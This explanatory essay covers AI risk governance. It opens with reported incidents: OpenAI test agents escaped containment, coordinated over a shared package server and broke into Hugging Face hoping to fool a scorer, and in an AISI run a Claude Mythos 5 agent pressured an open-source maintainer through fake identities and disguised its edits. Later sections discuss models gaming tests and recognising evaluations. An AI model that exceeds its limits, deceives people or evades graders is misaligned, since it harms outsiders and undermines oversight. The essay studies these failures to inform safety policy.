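OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its public products. It also left out the usual system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. To contain the agents, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server that they all shared.

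OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to a research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

The trouble had started in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others began using the server as a message board. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed under the agents' traffic on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests on July 7. The people leading the response did not yet realise that the agents had been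 communicating.

The agents had a new message board within about a day. By July 9 some agents had reached the internet through another flaw in the server, and on July 10 one found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

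Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20, a week after the lockout, that its agents were involved.

### What the agents were after

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, at most a few per cent of the agents in the test, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part.

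Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task when they broke in. The agents believed, however, that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's report emphasises the agents' search for solutions. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

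OpenAI did not have the scorer they feared. It wasn't checking the records, so an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the flag. Those marks would not have measured hacking ability, so the test was unreliable as well as unsafe.

Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). These concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

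The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught Sol making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are more reliable than the classification of motives, because the counts come from server records and the investigators had no time to check the classification carefully.

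### AISI's test with an open internet connection

AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant that none had to break out to get online. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

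| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI reported that this was the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

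The table's misbehaviour rates, 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are poor estimates of how the models generally behave because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine affected runs are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such an instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for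 earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran, so AISI's general security monitoring caught the traffic only afterwards.

AISI also cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions and in configurations the public can't buy, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. It also notes that the agents did not try to escape the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

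AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, though a busier or more trusting one might have accepted it. A member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

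### Harm without a malicious user

Unlike a chemical that leaks from its container, an agent pursuing a task can look for a way out and choose whom to reach. An exposure assessment based on the access OpenAI granted in its test would have listed little more than a sandbox and a package server. The agents created part of the exposure themselves by using that access to reach the internet, then obtaining other people's credentials, and then gaining access to Hugging Face's production systems.

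The formula N × m × s × u can't describe this if m is the share of users who attempt harm. The testers at OpenAI and AISI wanted no attack on outsiders, so m was zero and the formula predicts no harm, however capable the model and however weak the safeguards. Harm that a model does unasked needs the version of the formula that counts tasks instead of users:

Expected unasked harmful events = T × p × c × v

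Here T is the number of tasks, p the model's propensity, c the chance that controls fail and v the chance that the action succeeds. A developer would add this product to the product for misuse. Checking users' identities lowers m but does not change p.

Propensity is therefore a third quantity, alongside hazard and exposure. A highly capable model that almost never ignores limits could be safe to run with powerful tools, provided its users were trustworthy, while a weaker model that regularly ignores them might be unsafe.

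Tests of maximum capability tend to raise several terms of the product at once. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which made T large, and gave some of them far more computing power than its customers can buy. It removed controls, which raised c. It also set many tasks that may have had no legitimate solution, which appears to have raised p.

### How propensity varies with the situation

In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If the agents were working on the whole set, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The same models could have shown a much lower propensity in a test with short, solvable tasks.

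A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the tests used the system prompt and software of its commercial products. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. These findings are reassuring about customers' use of the models but worrying about research settings, where staff routinely leave those safeguards out.

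Training can change propensity too. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. In some training tasks, agents got a reward after breaking the intended limits. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden software library, found a way to copy it instead. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. Lax containment had thus helped make a model more inclined to break containment, whereas a chemical doesn't become more hazardous because its container leaks.

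Agents also don't act independently. Suppose a test runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, the expected number that get out is one. Now suppose they share a message board, and 700 will follow as soon as any agent finds a way out. The chance that at least one does is 63%, so the expected number outside is about 440. A tester who studied the agents one at a time would underestimate this number several hundredfold. In this respect, the risk from agents is more like that from an infection than a chemical, because one case can cause others.

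### Changes to the tests

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, and it is adding network controls that limit which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its new rule of thumb is that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits.

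OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package server from its research environment and shut down the research model. It paused some training for two weeks and began work on closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and stronger isolation with several independent barriers.

Some of these controls make capability tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up research or download tools the way an attacker would, so its score may understate the hazard. Live monitoring affects realism less. Testers have to disable refusals and misuse classifiers to learn whether a model can attack the assigned target, but they can keep a monitor that stops it from attacking anyone else. This monitor would lower the measured hazard only if it also interrupted legitimate steps in the test.

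In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in hacking tests.

### A test with forbidden targets

OpenAI used the incident to design a test of propensity. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting but off-limits targets in a simulated environment around them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it didn't avoid the targets simply by refusing the tasks. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to block one of its actions.

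The difference between 56% and zero is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement in situations like the test, but it doesn't show that Astra's propensity is zero. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 100, a true rate of 3% would still be compatible with the result, and at that rate 10,000 similar tasks would produce about 300 attempts.

Astra did worse in AISI's simulated hacking exercises. It sometimes attacked outside targets when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but almost never when they ruled it out more explicitly. These results are compatible with OpenAI's if Astra respects limits it recognises but is less reliable about unstated ones.

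Developers can also train a model, intentionally or not, to do well on known tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught their models to game them. OpenAI developed Astra's safeguards with the lessons of the incident in mind, so a test modelled on the incident is less independent than one Astra's trainers had never thought of.

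### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Testers can exclude trials in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but they will miss those in which it recognises the test without saying so.

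A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly distort a measured propensity. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of trials and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The tester measures a rate of 0.5%. If the model behaves the same way in real tasks but suspects a test in only 10% of them, it misbehaves in 4.5%, nine times the measured rate. More trials would make the tester's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real tasks.

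Suspicion can also push the estimate the other way, because a model that takes an exercise for a game may attack targets that it would leave alone if it believed they were real. Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges usually are games in which the aim is to break in. AISI's uncertainty about what its agent believed matters because, if the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive real people. The maintainer was at the same risk either way.

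Mythos 5's good alignment ranking did not predict how it would behave when given a hard task and an open internet connection, although Anthropic's warning about the model proved accurate. Anthropic had judged it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, ahead of all other earlier Claude models, and better aligned than models from other developers. In the same assessment, Anthropic warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware of breaking the rules. A few weeks later, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

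If a model never oversteps a limit in a test it may recognise, that is good evidence that it can identify the limit and work within it, but weaker evidence that it will do so when it thinks nobody is checking. Testers can strengthen the evidence by replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks for Astra, and by comparing test results with records from live monitors. A developer who wants to rely on an estimate that the model rarely oversteps limits also needs controls that would work if the estimate were wrong.

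### Internal use as exposure

A developer can expose other people to a model without releasing it to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had criticised the industry for treating public release as the point at which a model must be safe. Checking safety at release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so a check that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

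Internal models can also threaten the company that runs them. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model took administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters during another test. OpenAI now says that severe harm from hacking could come either from people misusing a model or from the model acting without authorisation, and accepts that the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release.

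AI companies may have weaker controls on their own use of models than on their customers' use. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say AI companies have often failed to deploy safeguards internally. In an invented example, a model takes a harmful action once in a million tasks. The public gives it 100 million tasks a year, monitors miss 1% of the harmful actions, and one missed action in 1,000 succeeds because the model's tools are limited. The expected number of harmful events is 0.001 a year. Inside the company, the model does only a million tasks a year, but monitors miss half of its harmful actions, and 10% of those succeed because the model can reach valuable systems. The expected number is then 0.05 a year, which is fifty times the public figure even though the model does a hundredth as many tasks.

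By late 2026 this had become a dispute about policy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on debates within and around the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and people were discussing whether to keep future models internal. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

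### Should the public get a model first?

Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that labs should use only publicly released models for internal research, because the gap between internal and public models hides progress from outsiders and intensifies the race between developers. Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period before a new model helps to build a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes an amendment that would require a company to deploy the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor.

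AdamYedidia (2026) argues in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get past its safeguards, but that using it to build more powerful models is even riskier. On this view, a company should take the smaller risk first, and if it can't make that risk acceptable, it should not take the larger one.

This argument is persuasive when the concern is unauthorised action. A company that holds a model back because the model ignores limits should also hesitate to give it access to the company's code and computing clusters. Public use would reveal problems that the company's testers had missed, and outsiders would have a reason to look for them.

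The reasoning is much weaker for misuse. A company might trust a few hundred employees with a model that helps people write exploits, just as a laboratory can keep a pathogen that no shop should sell. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview after an alignment review, then withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. A rule that required public release as a condition of internal use would have pushed Anthropic to release it before its partners had time to fix the flaws the model had found.

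A publicly released model isn't necessarily safe in a research setting either. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, but some of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face when they ran without the safeguards that customers get. Patel's rule would need a second rule requiring comparable safeguards or strong containment during internal use.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Delaying only the public release reduces misuse but leaves the company free to run the model with more access and fewer outside observers.

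### Internal use under strict limits

A company can't learn much about a model without running it, so the practical alternative to banning internal use is to limit what staff may use the model for. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, because problems involving groups of agents or long tasks take longer to appear. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

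The proposal doesn't make models public, so it avoids adding to misuse, but it also gives outsiders less to examine than Patel's rule would. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier primer on governing internal use, raises the possibility that companies could become more open by sharing information about their internal systems with governments in exchange for access to energy and better security.

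Another option is to restrict how much AI research a company does, whatever model it uses. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on the share of computing power spent on improving capabilities with a lag, a rule that research may use only models at least some months old. It rates the cap, which would slow progress immediately, as equal to or slightly better than the lag, and a combination of the two as best. A lag does more to reduce exposure to any particular model, because it gives testers time to find a dangerous propensity before the model has wide access to the company's systems. A cap alone would let a company use its newest model immediately, though on a smaller scale.

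Each of these limits has to account for the risk from testing itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability evaluation, which a rule against broad internal use would normally exempt. annawang's proposal sets conditions on work during the wait, and those conditions may matter more than the length of the wait, because ninety days of testing in OpenAI's July environment would have given the agents that long to find a way out.

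## Rules that limit capability and rules that limit risk

Compute caps and waiting periods restrict how a company uses its models. Other rules restrict the models themselves, in three ways. Under a capability threshold, a developer must add safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. A capability cap bars developers from building a more capable model until some condition holds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, so it also takes users and safeguards into account.

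| | Capability threshold | Capability cap | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | What the model can do in tests of particular dangers | The model's general ability | Every step between access and harm |
| An easy way to game it | Test the model weakly, or read the wording narrowly | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Pick a slightly low estimate for each step |
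| If exposure rises after approval | The model stays on the same side of the threshold | The model stays under the cap | The estimate rises, provided someone recalculates it |

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm directly. One of their examples caps how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A company that releases a model just below a capability threshold also accepts some risk, but it may never have worked out how much.

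Older industries calculate risk and compare it with numerical limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think limits like these would make it harder for an AI company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The company could also direct its safety spending more consistently, and its policy wouldn't have to prescribe particular safeguards before anyone knew which ones worked. The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates if they need them to release a product. Someone also has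 to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how to treat uncertainty, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

One proposal is to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a model of how harm could happen to find the capability at which risk would exceed that limit. The company makes its day-to-day decisions mainly by testing for that capability. Under this proposal, risk thresholds should inform these decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve.

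The formula N × m × s × u illustrates the method. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 0.01 extra harmful events a year from the invented public service, which has ten million users and where an average of one attacker a year gets past the safeguards. The uplift, u, can then be at most 0.01, or one percentage point. The developer would look for a test result that corresponds to that uplift and make that result its capability threshold.

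This threshold is correct only for the exposure used to calculate it. If the service grows to 30 million users, the highest acceptable uplift falls to a third of a point, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer instead gives the model to 5,000 vetted users without safeguards, even a model that guaranteed success would cause an expected 0.005 events a year, so the programme would need no capability threshold at these rates. A company that applies one threshold to every release will be too strict about some or too lax about others. It could reduce the problem by publishing the number of users and the safeguard failure rate it assumed, and revising the threshold when either changes.

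Company policies still rely mostly on capability thresholds. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic has since kept its thresholds but added regular Risk Reports that estimate the remaining risk. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, which had High and Critical thresholds. DeepSeek's December policy ranks models by comparing them with other models and adds fixed red lines. None of these three companies has set a numerical limit on the probability of harm.

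### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own scores to start the comparison.

Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text but hasn't yet practised tasks through reinforcement learning. To calculate it, a tester shows the model some new text and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of n tokens:

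log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a 40% probability would score 0.92, and one that gave every correct token 50% would score 0.69. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning. According to the article, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

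OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

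### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

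| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also improved from 130 to 140 with nearly the same loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own data showed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

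In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Ivanov used a linear regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict each model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a perplexity cap would at most slow progress to roughly half its current speed (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The slowdown could be smaller under a real cap, because companies would put more money into kinds of training the cap didn't cover.

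Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss got worse but the model did not. Ivanov's extreme example is a very able model that never writes one letter of the alphabet, so its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A subtler trick would be to train the model to give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one harmless word that accounts for one in every 1,000 tokens of the test text. This would raise the log-perplexity by about 0.046, more than half of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who looked at the scores for individual words would catch this, but might miss the effect of a slightly unusual mix of training data.

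The third drawback is that companies will probably do more reinforcement learning if a rule limits only pretraining. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's experience with the research model that attacked Hugging Face supports the concern, since some of its training tasks had rewarded agents for breaking the intended limits. A perplexity cap could therefore slow capability growth while increasing the propensity of models below the cap to cause harm unasked.

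Comparing scores between companies is difficult too. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,200 for each. A model that divides the text into 1,300 tokens scores 0.92, and one that divides it into 1,600 scores 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy. Differences in the test text are harder to remove, because each company measures loss on its own data.

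Most of these objections apply to using perplexity by itself, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan would add the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check the results for models that outsiders can't use. This approach would be much harder to game than a single number, but it would require the capability testing that perplexity had seemed to make unnecessary. That testing would raise the same doubts about elicitation and about models that recognise tests.

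### A cap compared with chemical law

Like the EU's hazard-based pesticide law, a capability cap doesn't depend on an estimate of exposure, which is its main strength. Because the developer doesn't build the model, the cap also covers dangers that a rule about public release would miss, such as theft of the weights or an attack during internal testing. The cap's main weakness, which the pesticide law shares, is that it can prevent uses that would have carried very little risk, such as a hospital running a capable model with no internet access.

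EU regulators put a pesticide in a cancer category because of evidence about cancer, whereas perplexity isn't evidence of any particular harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity score. A perplexity cap is closer to the EU's REACH rule on very persistent chemicals, which regulators can apply without proof of toxicity. Similarly, if more general ability tends to bring unexpected dangers, developers may want better monitoring before they know what those dangers are.

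OpenAI's proposed cap is also temporary, and lifting it depends on how well people can monitor models. Since monitoring is a safeguard, the proposal is less purely hazard-based than it looks. A temporary cap also creates a problem that pesticide regulators don't have. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force and could use them all at once when it ended, so capability might jump. He prefers limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

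A cap on capability does not limit exposure to models below the cap. A developer could connect a model that scored just under it to a bank's systems, or publish the model's weights, without breaking the rule. So even a well-designed cap would need to be combined with rules about release.

### Estimating risk step by step

Using a risk threshold directly requires an estimate of the risk. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries make such estimates through probabilistic risk assessment. They set out the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the probability of each step. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence to get the probability of that sequence, then add the results to get the total probability of the accident.

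Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in a way its assessors didn't foresee, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package server as a message board.

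Their adapted version starts with a broad list of a model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and affordances, so that assessors look beyond familiar dangers. They then trace how each one could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in wide bands, typically orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card of estimated risks.

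An invented example shows how the uncertainty builds up. It estimates how often people using a public model will cause a severe cyberattack that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

| Step | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 3.2 to 32 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.1 | 0.032 to 0.32 |
| Extra chance, due to the model, of getting into the target | 0.05 | 0.016 to 0.16 |
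| Chance that the defenders don't stop the attack in time | 0.2 | 0.063 to 0.63 |
| Chance that the attack then causes severe harm | 0.1 | 0.032 to 0.32 |

The central estimates multiply to 0.001 attacks a year, or one every thousand years. Each range covers one order of magnitude, which is narrower than is realistic for most of these quantities. If every step is at the low end of its range, the estimate is about 0.000003 attacks a year, and if every step is at the high end, it is about 0.3, which is 100,000 times higher.

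The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the final answer is about 0.00008 to 0.013, still a factor of about 170. But the errors probably aren't independent, because an assessor who underestimates attackers' skill will tend to be wrong about several steps at once. The true uncertainty is then between the two results, and larger still if the assessor has left out an entire route to harm. The first forecasts of a major biological outbreak that Parry and colleagues collected varied about as much.

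Suppose the limit is 0.01 attacks a year. The central estimate is a tenth of that, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. The average over all the possible rates is about 0.0034, more than three times the central estimate, because a few very high possible rates pull it up. The model would pass on the central estimate or the average but fail on the top of the 90% range, so a risk threshold has to specify which figure counts. A cautious regulator could use the top of the range, much as toxicologists use the cautious end of the interval for a benchmark dose. This would reward developers for gathering better evidence.

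Better capability tests would remove only some of the uncertainty, because they mainly inform the third step in the table. Even if a perfect test removed all doubt about that step, the final range would still span a factor of 100. Most of the remaining doubt concerns attackers, safeguards and defenders, and developers publish much less evidence about these.

An assessor can also easily game the estimate without inventing anything. Suppose an honest calculation gives 0.05 attacks a year, five times the limit. Lowering each of the five inputs by a third reduces the estimate to 0.0066, which is under the limit, and keeps every input well within its plausible range. Wisakanto and colleagues require written reasons for each figure, which at least gives an outside reviewer something to check.

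These calculations are more dependable for comparing two options. If a new classifier halves the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, it halves the estimated risk whatever the other four numbers are, as long as they stay the same. A developer can therefore learn which safeguard would reduce risk most even if nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of 100. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, recommended quantitative risk tiers that connect dangerous capabilities to expected harm, and systematic qualitative modelling where numbers aren't feasible.

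### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a capability threshold with a risk assessment. Following the code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, but CSET thinks its practices may shape expectations in other countries. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models that pose systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. By default, a developer must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

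The code doesn't use the toxicologists' terms, but most of its sources of risk fit them:

| In the code | In the terms used for chemicals |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws | Hazard |
| Propensities, such as a tendency to deceive | Neither; a chemical has no equivalent |
| Access to tools and computing power | Exposure, though it also changes the results of capability tests |
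| Release strategy, number of users, ease of removing the guardrails | Exposure |
| Number, skill and motivation of malicious actors | Exposure |

The chapter applies to models, not to the products that companies build with them. Even so, under its principle of contextual assessment, developers should consider the software that people will foreseeably connect to a model and the computing power it will have in use. This partly meets Khlaaf's demand that someone define the conditions under which a general-purpose model operates.

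AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the process as a cycle. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. In the analysis, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or as a verbal rating such as "moderate". To decide what is acceptable, however, it normally defines tiers in terms of capability, to which it may add propensities or risk estimates. The code is therefore close to the compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommended, except that each company sets its own tiers and no regulator has to set a risk limit first.

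The decision applies to development and use as well as release. An unacceptable risk should therefore also stop a company from continuing to train a model or running it internally.

The code is most specific about exposure when a model or its use changes. A developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been seriously undermined. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems, and serious incidents or near misses. Before putting a deliberate change of this kind on the market, the developer must complete a full new assessment of the systemic risks. For example, if internet access made a material difference,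 a company adding it to a public model couldn't rely only on tests run without it.

The developer is the first to judge which changes are material, so it could game the rule by introducing tools one at a time and treating each as a minor change. User growth is also easier to overlook than a new tool, because it happens gradually and nobody has to approve it.

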